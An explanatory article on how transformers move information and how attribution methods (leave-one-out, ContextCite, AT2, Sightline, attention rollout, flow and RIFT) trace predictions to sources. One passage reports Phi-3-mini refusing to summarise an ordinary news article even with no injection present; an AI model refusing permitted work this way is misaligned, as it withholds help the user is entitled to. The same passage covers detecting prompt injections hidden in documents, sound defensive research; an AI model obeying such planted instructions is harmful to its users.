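# How transformers combine information from several sources, and the attribution methods that trace it

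## How a transformer moves and adds information

A transformer is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on the simple task of predicting what comes next, but Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that this task reveals little about how a trained model performs it. Attribution methods partly explain how a model reaches a prediction by assigning shares of that prediction to sources. A source may be a word of the prompt, a whole passage, an intermediate result computed elsewhere in the text, or knowledge stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

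A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table of embeddings. The vector may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. For the prompt "Anna lives in Lyon. Ben lives in Oslo. Anna's city is", the right continuation is "Lyon", but the model makes its prediction at the last position, where the embedding represents only the token "is". The model therefore has to move information about Lyon to that position and favour Lyon over Oslo.

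### The residual stream

From the embedding onwards, the model keeps one vector at every token position. Each layer computes an update to that vector and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream, and most work on attribution has adopted their description. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$,

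$$x_i^{\ell} \;=\; x_i^{\ell-1} \;+\; \sum_{h} o_i^{\ell,h} \;+\; m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters the layer, $o_i^{\ell,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network after the heads. The embedding, the heads and the MLP layers are the model's components. Substituting the equation into itself layer by layer shows that the vector at any depth equals the token's embedding plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added at that position so far.

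The residual stream is a running sum of what the components add to it, and does no computing of its own. Whatever a component adds stays there until a later component adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons remove what earlier layers added in this way. The sum is an obvious starting point for dividing credit among components because each one already has its own term.

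### Heads and MLP layers

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At every position it multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, by taking their dot product and dividing it by the square root of the head's dimension. A function called softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights $a_{ij}$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head averages the values with these weights, and an output matrix maps the average back into the residual stream. The head's write is therefore

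$$o_i^{\ell,h} \;=\; \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{\ell,h}\; W_{OV}^{\ell,h}\, \hat{x}_j^{\ell-1}$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ is the stream at position $j$ after normalisation (explained below) and $W_{OV}$ is the product of the output and value matrices.

Elhage and colleagues split the head into two parts based on this formula. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from a position it attends to. In the Lyon example, a useful head at "is" would need a QK circuit that matches "is" with the position of "Lyon" and an OV circuit that uses the information there to make the word "Lyon" a more likely output.

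As originally described, the transformer concatenates the outputs of all heads in a layer and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and adding the products gives the same result, so heads can be treated as separate terms in a sum without approximation. Each head handles only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can write to parts that do not overlap.

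The MLP layer takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are called neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as there are dimensions in the stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the layer's output as a sum over neurons, each adding a fixed vector scaled by how strongly the neuron is active. They follow earlier work in interpreting the layer as similar to a memory, where a neuron's incoming weights detect a pattern and its outgoing weights store what to add when the pattern is present. A fact that isn't in the prompt, such as which country Lyon is in, can enter the stream this way. In a standard transformer, the MLP layers hold about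 two thirds of the parameters.

Current models normalise the stream before each of these blocks. The older form, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Except for the division, these steps amount to a fixed linear map plus a fixed offset, which researchers can fold into the neighbouring matrices.

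After the last layer the model normalises once more and takes the dot product of the final vector with one stored vector per vocabulary token. These numbers are the logits, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. Attribution work often uses the logit difference, the logit of one token minus that of a contrasting one, here "Lyon" minus "Oslo". If $u$ is the difference between the two stored vectors, with RMSNorm's learned scale folded in, then

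$$\text{logit difference} \;=\; \frac{1}{s} \sum_{c} u \cdot c$$

where $c$ runs over everything that components wrote at the last position and $s$ is the size by which the final normalisation divided. The vector $u$ is the answer direction: whatever a component writes along it favours Lyon, and whatever it writes against it favours Oslo.

### Only attention crosses positions

Attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another, because the MLP and the normalisation at each position take in only that position's vector. Elhage and colleagues illustrated this with a model that has no layers, just embeddings and output vectors. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

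Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, proved a more general version and checked the proof by computer. If no chain of attention leads from one position to another, a small change at the first has no first-order effect at the second. A chain may pass through positions in between, which makes it harder to trace tokens. After the first layer, the vector at "Lyon" contains information about more than that token. A head may already have added something from "Anna" or "lives", and a head in layer 10 that attends to the position of "Lyon" copies from the whole mixture. Crediting a position in a middle layer is therefore not the same as crediting the token there.

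The amount of information that takes indirect routes depends on the model and the task. Xu and colleagues studied prompts that programs assemble from templates, and measured how the content of each filled-in slot reached the output. In the open model Qwen3-8B, the direct route, in which the positions that produce the output attend directly to the slot, accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing the slot. Other routes therefore accounted for a fair amount of the effect, even on tasks where direct copying is common.

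Some recent architectures move or add information differently. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions by carrying a running summary along the text. Xu and colleagues show that in one common design a token can shrink everything the summary held before it, and that this effect is independent of how strongly later positions read that token. Other designs change the residual sum, and *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes two of them. Attention Residuals replaces the plain sum of earlier outputs with one whose weights depend on the content, and Hyper-Connections keeps several parallel streams per token and mixes them. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, released what they call the first open model of a constrained multi-stream type because so little was known about the internals of such models. The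 plain sum is still the most common design, and *GHC* (2026), which proposes a replacement, calls it the backbone of modern language models.

### Attention weight is not contribution

Suppose a head at the last position of the Lyon prompt attends to only two tokens, with weight 0.9 on a marker that opens the text and 0.1 on "Lyon". Suppose also that their value vectors, once mapped back into the stream, score 0.2 and 3.0 along the answer direction. If we ignore the final division by $s$, which affects both alike, the marker contributes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "Lyon" contributes 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30. "Lyon" therefore adds more to the answer than the marker does, even though it gets a ninth as much attention.

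Elhage and colleagues observed that a real head with nothing to match often puts its attention on a default token, such as the first one, whose value vector is small, so the head adds little. They therefore plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vectors. This product still doesn't show whether a head supports the answer, since a long vector may point away from the answer direction. In an extreme case that Xu and colleagues use in a proof, a head puts nearly all its weight on one token but moves no information, because its OV circuit maps every vector to zero.

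The example also shows that "what did the prediction depend on?" can mean several things. It can mean which inputs mattered, in which case the answer is a list of tokens or passages. It can also mean which components carried the information, in which case the answer is a list of heads and MLP layers. Ferrando and colleagues treat these as separate families, input attribution and model component attribution. A further question is why the head attended to "Lyon" and not to "Oslo". The name "Anna" must play a part, because it tells the two cities apart, but this head copied nothing from either occurrence of "Anna". A method that follows only copied vectors through this head would therefore attribute nothing to the name.

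Elhage and colleagues encountered the problem in what they named induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. When the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and copies that token. This works because a head in an earlier layer has added to each position the identity of the preceding token, and the induction head's keys include that information. The induction head's attention pattern shows what it copies and from where, but not the earlier head it depends on. Explaining an attention weight requires decomposing the scores that went into the softmax.

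### Contribution and causal effect

A contribution is the part of a vector or score that a method assigns to a source in the computation the model ran. A causal effect is the change in the output when someone removes or replaces a source or component and reruns the model. A source's leave-one-out effect is the causal effect of removing only that source. The two-token head shows how much contribution and causal effect can differ.

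The head's total score is 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.48. If the opening marker is deleted, the weight on "Lyon" rises from 0.1 to 1.0, because softmax weights must add up to 1, and the score rises to 3.0. The marker therefore made a small positive contribution of 0.18, but its presence lowered the score by 2.52. Both numbers are correct, since the first describes the computation that ran and the second compares it with a computation without the marker.

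The two agree if attention is frozen, meaning that the attention weights keep their observed values during the deletion. Elhage and colleagues describe this as running the model twice, recording the attention weights on the first run and forcing the model to reuse them on the second.

| Token | Attention weight | Score of its vector | Contribution | Drop in score if deleted, attention frozen | Drop in score if deleted, attention recomputed |
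|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −2.52 |
| "Lyon" | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

A component's direct effect on the logits can also differ from the effect of knocking it out, because later components respond to its output. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. When experimenters replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, the logit falls by only 0.2 because later components make up the other 0.3. Knocking out a component can also have a larger effect than its direct contribution. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out an early layer changed the output a great deal even though the layer had almost no direct effect on the logits, because early layers affect the output mostly through later ones.

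### Three steps that resist an exact split

If a transformer only added vectors and multiplied them by fixed matrices, each source would have an exact share of the output, and that share would equal the source's causal effect. Three other operations prevent this.

The softmax in each head is one of them, as deleting the marker showed. Each attention weight depends on the scores of all the positions the head can read, so a token's weight can't be attributed to that token alone.

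Normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector, and every source affects that size. If one source writes 3 along one axis and another writes 4 along a second axis, the vector's length is 5, and dividing by it reduces the first source's contribution to 0.6. Without the second source, the length would be 3 and the first source's contribution would be 1.0. Researchers usually hold the divisor at its observed value, so that the sources' separate contributions again add up to the output. Elhage and colleagues note that routes through different normalisations are rescaled differently, which makes their sizes hard to compare.

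The third is the MLP's activation function. Suppose a neuron outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and zero otherwise. If two sources each supply 1, the neuron outputs 1. Removing either source reduces the output to 0, so each has a causal effect of 1, and the two effects add up to twice the actual output. If neither source is present, adding just one leaves the output at 0. An even split seems fair here, but nothing in the computation determines it, and with unequal inputs, several rules for dividing the output give different answers.

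Freezing handles the first two steps reasonably well. In a model made only of attention layers, with attention weights and divisors fixed, Elhage and colleagues could write the logits as a linear function of the input tokens, with an exact share for each token. They could not extend this to MLP layers. Most of their paper concerns small models without MLPs, a restriction they called a major weakness.

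## Removing a source from the prompt and measuring the change

Measuring a leave-one-out effect takes two runs of the model, one with the source and one without it. If $x$ is the prompt and $f$ a score for the output, the effect of source $i$ is

$$\Delta_i \;=\; f(x) - f(x \setminus i)$$

where $x \setminus i$ is the prompt without that source. The score is usually the log-probability of the answer the model gave to the full prompt. On the second run the model doesn't write a new answer; it only scores the old one. Suppose "Lyon" has probability 0.9 in the earlier example, and deleting "Anna lives in Lyon" cuts this to 0.01. The effect is then ln 0.9 − ln 0.01, or about 4.5. If deleting "Ben lives in Oslo" raises the probability to 0.95, that sentence has an effect of about −0.05, so it was a slight distraction.

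Measuring the effect of removing a source requires no theory of what happens inside the model, so researchers use removal to grade most other methods. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) grade attribution scores in two ways in *ContextCite*. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the answer's log-probability when they remove the $k$ highest-scoring sources together. For the linear datamodeling score (LDS), they remove many random subsets of the sources, add up the scores of the sources that remain each time, and compute the rank correlation between those sums and the answer's actual probability. An LDS of 1 means the sums rank all the removals in the same order as the actual probabilities do.

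Leave-one-out requires one forward pass per source, plus one for the full prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used contexts from TyDi QA, a set of questions about whole Wikipedia articles. These contexts had 166 sentences on average and 872 at most. Removing each pair of sentences in turn from an article of average length would take another 13,695 passes.

### Deletion, masking and replacement

Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that says John lives in Boston and Charlie lives in New York, then says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. The measured effect then reflects both the lost fact and a new, false one. Deletion also moves all later text to earlier positions. Changes in meaning are a bigger problem with smaller sources, since deleting single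 words leaves broken grammar. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words instead of sentences, their method predicted the effects of removal less well, and they suspect that strong dependencies between words are partly why.

Masking replaces the source with a neutral placeholder. If the placeholder is the same length as the source, the rest of the prompt keeps its position. But "Anna lives in [blank]" is an odd sentence too, and a model may treat the blank as something to fill in or as a sign that the answer is missing.

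Replacing a token with a similar one, such as "Lyon" with "Nice", keeps the grammar intact, but the result then measures the effect of Lyon compared with Nice, not the effect of removing Lyon. If the prompt ended with "Anna's country is", the swap would not change the answer, because both cities are in France, even though the answer depends on that sentence. A replacement can also contradict the rest of the prompt, for instance if a later sentence says Anna walks along the Rhône, which flows through Lyon but not Nice.

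Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They took 906 input-output pairs from Qwen3-8B's most confident answers and reran the model with the input replaced by a value another language model wrote, with it replaced by values from three other pairs, and with it removed (leave-one-out). In 84 cases where the output did reflect the input, the written replacement left the output unchanged but another value changed it. Leave-one-out detected only 46.4% of these cases. A single intervention that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored a source.

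### ContextCite

ContextCite estimates the effects of all sources together from a few dozen random removals. It works as follows.

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random vector $v$ of zeros and ones that keeps each source with probability 1/2, and delete the sources marked 0.
3. Run the model on what remains and record the probability $p(v)$ of the original answer.
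4. Repeat this, typically 32 times.
5. Fit a linear model to the log-odds of the answer:

$$\ln \frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \;\approx\; b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The fit uses log-odds instead of probability because a linear function could predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. It uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets most of the coefficients to exactly zero.

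ContextCite did well on a question about the weather in Antarctica, where it had to estimate 98 coefficients from 32 runs, too few for ordinary regression to determine them. The method relies on most sentences being irrelevant to any given statement. If only $k$ of $d$ sources matter, the number of runs needs to grow roughly as $k \log d$. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had nearly all the weight, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

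Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA (questions that require several documents) and CNN DailyMail (news summaries). With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi. They report that ContextCite takes 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the runs can be done in parallel and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

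*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reran the comparison on newer models. On Llama 3 8B, ContextCite's LDS was 0.97 on TyDi QA, 0.87 on HotpotQA and 0.94 on CNN DailyMail. AttriBoT, an approximation of leave-one-out that needs less compute, scored 0.88, 0.76 and 0.85 on the same datasets. But on Qwen3-8B, AttriBoT had the larger top-1 drop on TyDi QA, 99.8 against 61.7. Trinh and colleagues point out that each measure favours the method built on the same operation. LDS tests how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, which favours ContextCite, and the top-1 drop tests how well it finds the single removal with the largest effect, which favours AttriBoT.

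A linear fit also misses some dependencies. It can fail when several sources contain the same information, because the answer changes only when all of them are removed. It can also miss a source when one part of the answer depends on an earlier part. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may be attributed to no source, because the first already supplies the year.

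Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, though some of the test sets had only about 20 examples. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, and it also refused when the injection was removed. ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation instead of the injected text.

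### AT2

ContextCite starts from scratch for every answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, move the cost into a single round of training. Their method, AT2, scores a source by a weighted sum of the attention it receives:

$$\tau_i \;=\; \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the total attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ puts on the tokens of source $i$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ sets how much that head counts toward the score. To learn the coefficients, the researchers remove random subsets of sources from many training examples and adjust $\theta$ until the scores predict the effects of the removals. The method can then score the sources for a new answer without removing any of them, using attention weights that the model computes anyway.

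Heads differ greatly in how useful they are for this. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's field goals, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. Averaging all three would obscure the useful head's signal. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run many removals per example, both for passages in the context and for a reasoning model's intermediate thoughts, and that it is several times more efficient. In *RCSTAT*, Mahapatra, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) select about 2% of heads without such training, by comparing attention scores before the softmax.

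The earlier objection that attention weight is not contribution also applies to AT2. It learns only which heads' attention tends to correlate with removal effects, and doesn't account for what each head copies. It can therefore be wrong when a usually reliable head attends to a passage without using it.

### When the answer is already in the weights

Deleting the first sentence of the prompt "Paris is the capital of France. The capital of France is" barely changes the answer, because the model has the fact in its weights. Xu and colleagues give a bound for such cases. If the answer has probability at least $m$ both with and without a source, removing the source changes the answer's log-probability by at most $(1-m)/m$. For $m = 0.99$ that is about 0.01, however much the model used the sentence.

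Whether the low score is a mistake depends on the kind of attribution. Contributive attribution is meant to find what caused the model to give an answer, and corroborative attribution is meant to find what supports the answer. The sentence about Paris fully supports the answer, but the model didn't need it to give that answer, so a tool that displays removal scores as citations would leave the sentence out.

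Trinh and colleagues put the knowledge into the weights by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models on cybersecurity texts. This raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions asked without context from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. They then built 1,987 test items, each with a question and six relevant passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of fine-tuning.

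They tested ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly halves the context and keeps the most influential parts. For each token of the answer, TokenShapley takes the model's final-layer vector and finds the context tokens with the most similar vectors. It divides credit among these tokens using a version of the Shapley value, a rule for sharing a joint result, then adds up each passage's positive credits.

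After fine-tuning, the scores of the three methods based on the answer's probability shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. The order of the passages changed under every method. Agreement between the original and fine-tuned models' rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top ranks count most. Trinh and colleagues also used the scores to guess which passages the fine-tuning had covered. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

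They read these results as a failure of all four methods. The falling scores do confirm that a removal score depends on what the model has learned as well as on the passage. The ranking result is harder to interpret, because two random orderings of six passages would agree at about 0.3 on this scale. The lowest values are therefore close to chance, and fine-tuning on unrelated text might change the ranking almost as much. The guessing test used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without context, so removing either kind of passage should change little, and even a perfect measure of causal effect could not distinguish them.

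The accuracy measurements give better evidence of how much the passages overlap. With Qwen3-32B before fine-tuning, providing only the three passages TracLLM ranked highest preserved the full accuracy gain from the context, but removing those three eliminated only 44% of the gain. The remaining passages evidently supplied much of the same information.

Running the model once more with no context shows whether it can produce the answer from memory. If the answer stays likely, a low score does not show that a passage is irrelevant. Replacing the passage with a false version can then reveal whether the model reads it, though the result also depends on how the model settles conflicts between the prompt and its memory.

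### Sightline

Xu and colleagues built Sightline for programs that fill a prompt template with data and act on the model's output. These programs may need to track which inputs the output reflects, for instance to stop untrusted text from triggering an action. Xu and colleagues count an input as flowing to the output if the output visibly reflects the input's content, either directly or through a decision that the content determined. By this definition, the sentence about Paris flows to the output even if the model would have answered "Paris" without it.

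Sightline runs the model once over the recorded prompt and output. For every head, it measures the average attention from the output to the input, the peak attention, and the input's share of the head's total attention to the prompt. This gives 3,456 numbers for Qwen3-8B, all on a log scale. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples combines them into one score. Some of its weights are negative, so attention from certain heads counts as evidence against a flow.

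The test data came from 2,842 places in open-source programs where the code calls a language model, across 2,103 families of related repositories. It included 4,918 input–output pairs for each of four models. Three large models supplied the labels by discussion and majority vote. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs did not reach the output.

To calibrate the score, Xu and colleagues draw one true flow from each of $n$ repository families, sort the scores, and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest, with $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. For 1,000 families and $\alpha$ = 1%, this is the tenth-lowest score. If new programs resemble the calibration set, the chance of missing a true flow is at most 1%. This procedure works for any score, so scores can be compared by how many false flows they remove at the same miss rate.

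| Method | Overall accuracy (macro-F1) | Ranking with the input copied twice more (AUROC) | Ranking on the most confident outputs (AUROC) | False flows removed at a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 75.2–78.8 | 54.0–68.8 | 84.2–88.9 | 13.2–18.9% |
| Replacement | 78.7–80.5 | 88.3–91.8 | 87.3–90.1 | 15.0–22.2% |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 64.9–90.4 | 89.4–90.2 | 14.6–18.8% |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 88.2–99.6 | 87.9–89.4 | 1.1–37.7% |
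| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 99.0–100.0 | 90.9–96.0 | 43.9–65.6% |

The ranges cover the four models. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for flows and non-flows, and a method that labels every input a flow gets about 47. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a true flow above a non-flow. When the prompt contained copies of a passage, AT2 did far better than leave-one-out even though it learned from removals, probably because attention heads still attend to a passage when removing it no longer affects the output.

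Sightline has an advantage here because it was trained on the kind of label the test uses, whereas leave-one-out measures something different. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the other methods the same labels and some basic facts about each call, but those methods still scored 3.2 to 23.8 points lower than Sightline. To check without relying on labels, they planted unique names and numbers in prompts, and Sightline flagged all 476 cases in which the output repeated one. The 1% guarantee holds only on average. In a separate run on Qwen3-8B that allowed 5% misses overall, Sightline missed 10.1% of the flows in the most confident fifth of outputs.

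Sightline also works when one model reads another's recorded prompts and outputs. Using Qwen3-8B's attention to judge the three other models' flows was about as accurate as using their own. This is convenient for closed models, but a score from a second model's attention can only show which inputs an output reflects, not how the first model's heads and layers produced it.

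## Following attention weights from layer to layer

AT2 and Sightline need training data to learn which heads to rely on, but an older family of methods needs none. These methods follow attention weights through all the layers, so they can credit a token for information that reached the output through another position.

Suppose a two-layer model processes three tokens, with the same attention weights in both layers. Averaged over heads, position 2 puts weight 0.6 on position 1 and 0.4 on itself. Position 3 puts 0.1 on position 1, 0.7 on position 2 and 0.2 on itself. After the first layer, the vector at position 2 already contains information from token 1, and position 3 attends heavily to that vector in the second layer. The second layer's attention map shows only the weight of 0.1 between positions 3 and 1, so token 1 appears to hardly matter to position 3.

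In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) found the same problem in a six-layer transformer they had trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" marker and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between attention and these scores was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third, and 0.29 in the last.

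### One graph, three scores

Abnar and Zuidema turned the model into a graph with one node for every token at every layer. An edge runs from position $j$ in one layer to position $i$ in the next, with a weight taken from the matrix

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + I)$$

Here $A$ holds the attention weights averaged over heads, and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. Halving the sum makes each row add up to 1. It also assumes that every position takes half of its new vector from attention and keeps half of its old one, whatever the actual sizes. Methods that measure the lengths of the value vectors drop this assumption. For the three-token model,

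$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0.05 & 0.35 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

where each row is a reading position and each column a position it reads.

Attention rollout multiplies the weights along each route from a source to the last position and adds up the products. The last row of the product of all layers' $W$ matrices contains these sums. Token 2 has two routes in the example. It can stay at position 2 and then move to position 3 (0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245), or move first and then stay (0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21), so its score is 0.455.

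Attention flow treats each attention weight as the capacity of an edge and computes the maximum flow from the source to the last position. A route can carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge, and routes that share an edge must split its capacity. Token 2's two routes can each carry 0.35 and share no edges, so its flow is 0.70.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, proposed in October 2026 to score each token by its single best route. They treat $1/W$ as the electrical resistance of an edge, add up the resistances along each route, and keep only the route with the lowest total:

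$$\text{RIFT}(s) \;=\; \left( \min_{\text{routes } s \to t} \; \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{W^{\ell}_{j_\ell\, j_{\ell-1}}} \right)^{-1}$$

where $j_\ell$ is the position of the route after layer $\ell$, $t$ is the last position and $L$ is the number of layers. Token 2's better route has a resistance of 1/0.7 + 1/0.35, or about 4.3, which gives a score of 0.23. Token 3 has only one route, which stays at its own position and has a resistance of 1/0.6 + 1/0.6, or about 3.3.

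| Source | Rollout | Flow | Least resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.185 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Token 2 | 0.455 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Token 3 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Rollout and flow rank token 2 first, but least resistance ranks token 3 first. Token 3's only route is stronger than either of token 2's routes, but weaker than the two together. All three methods use the same weights, so they disagree only because they combine routes differently.

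Rollout would give exact contributions if attention were frozen, every head copied vectors unchanged, and the MLP layers added nothing. Real models break the last two conditions, so only experiments can show whether the score is useful. Abnar and Zuidema found that at the last layer of their verb model, the correlation with measured importance was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. They also compared the scores with gradients in a DistilBERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, where the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

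### Why adding up routes favours early tokens

In both of those models every position could read the whole text. Current language models are decoders, in which a position reads only itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would be biased towards early tokens in decoders, and counting the routes shows why. At each layer a route either stays where it is or moves to a later position, so the number of routes from position $s$ to position $t$ is

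$$N(s,t) = \binom{t-s+L-1}{L-1}$$

In a model with 28 layers, information from the second-to-last token can reach the last position by 28 routes, one for each layer at which it can move there. Information from a token 100 positions back can take about 3 × 10²⁷ routes.

Jin and colleagues prove what follows when every edge has the same weight $c$, so that the attention weights give no reason to prefer any token:

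- Rollout equals $c^L N(s,t)$, which grows roughly as the distance to the power $L-1$.
- Flow equals $c\,(t-s+1)$ if there are at least two layers, so it grows in proportion to the distance.
- RIFT equals $c/L$ for every token.

With three tokens and two layers, for instance, flow would give scores of $3c$, $2c$ and $c$, while RIFT would give $c/2$ to each.

Real attention weights are unequal and add up to 1 in each row, so the proposition describes a simplified case. Jin and colleagues also give an upper bound that holds for real weights. Everything that flows from position $s$ must enter the last position, in the last layer, from somewhere between $s$ and $t$. The flow therefore can't exceed the sum of the last layer's weights on those positions, and this sum shrinks as $s$ moves later. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, the flow exactly equaled this sum, so a token's score depended only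 on its position and the last layer's weights. In three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Rollout had a similar but weaker bias.

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, proposed correcting flow in decoders by rescaling it so that all tokens score the same when all edges have the same capacity. Their proposition gives $t-s+1$ as the divisor. This probably wouldn't help in a case like Qwen3-1.7B, where the last position's weight on itself is always at least one half, so the sum lies between 0.5 and 1 for every source. Dividing it by $t-s+1$ would mostly reverse the order and favour late tokens. Jin and colleagues tested only the uncorrected versions.

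Other work on flow has focused on whether it divides credit fairly. An earlier paper claimed that attention flows are Shapley values. Metzger and colleagues found a gap in its proof, which assumed that blocking one token's flow leaves the flow available to the others unchanged. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third position, but that position can pass on only 0.5. How much either token adds then depends on whether the other is already using that capacity. Metzger and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each token's flow separately and defining a group's total as the sum, which makes the flows Shapley values by definition, as they acknowledge.

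*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) addresses the related problem that several different flows can reach the same maximum. It adds a penalty term that leaves only one solution, but the optimisation takes longer as the prompt grows. FlowTracer, which *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) summarises, gives more weight to edges that lead to the part of the output in question. Even a fair division of the flow is weak evidence of causal effects if the flow mostly measures position.

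### Testing the single best route

Jin and colleagues tested their method on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Most prompts were artificial and asked the model to look up a letter in a list of records such as "river: M", to follow a chain of two records, or to return the first of two conflicting values. The others came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and had one-word answers the model could copy from the paragraph.

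In each prompt they chose 12 tokens and replaced each one twice, each time with a different random token of the same kind. In the artificial prompts they measured how much this changed the logit difference between the answer and a letter that never appeared as a value. For SQuAD they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. A token's measured effect was the average size of the two changes, regardless of direction.

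They had expected a score that lets current spread over all routes to work best. When the single-route score did better in an exploratory round, they fixed the code and the criteria for success before measuring effects on 576 new prompts, so the main result is unlikely to come from choosing the method after seeing the data. RIFT's average rank correlation with the measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68 across nine datasets. Rollout, flow and a score based only on distance from the answer never exceeded 0.37. Replacement effects are noisy, and two replacements of the same token agreed at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT predicted the effect of a single replacement 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did.

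Much of this correlation comes from finding the record that contains the answer. On the artificial tasks, a score that simply marked every token in the relevant records reached 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. RIFT did better on SQuAD. It beat a score that marked the answer and the nearby words shared with the question, and its correlation among the other words was 0.44 for Qwen3 and 0.42 for Llama.

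The tasks also suit a method that follows one route. In at least 94% of the prompts in every dataset, the best route from the token containing the answer went to the last position in a single jump. A much simpler score, the largest attention weight from the last position to a token in any layer, was therefore only 0.03 to 0.20 behind RIFT. Another single-route score, which rates each route by its weakest edge, tied with RIFT on four of the nine datasets. Following one route rather than adding them all up evidently matters more than the exact formula. Only 34 of the 576 prompts required the model to link two records. RIFT reached 0.68 on these, but the relevant records came right before the question, and a score based on distance alone reached 0.50.

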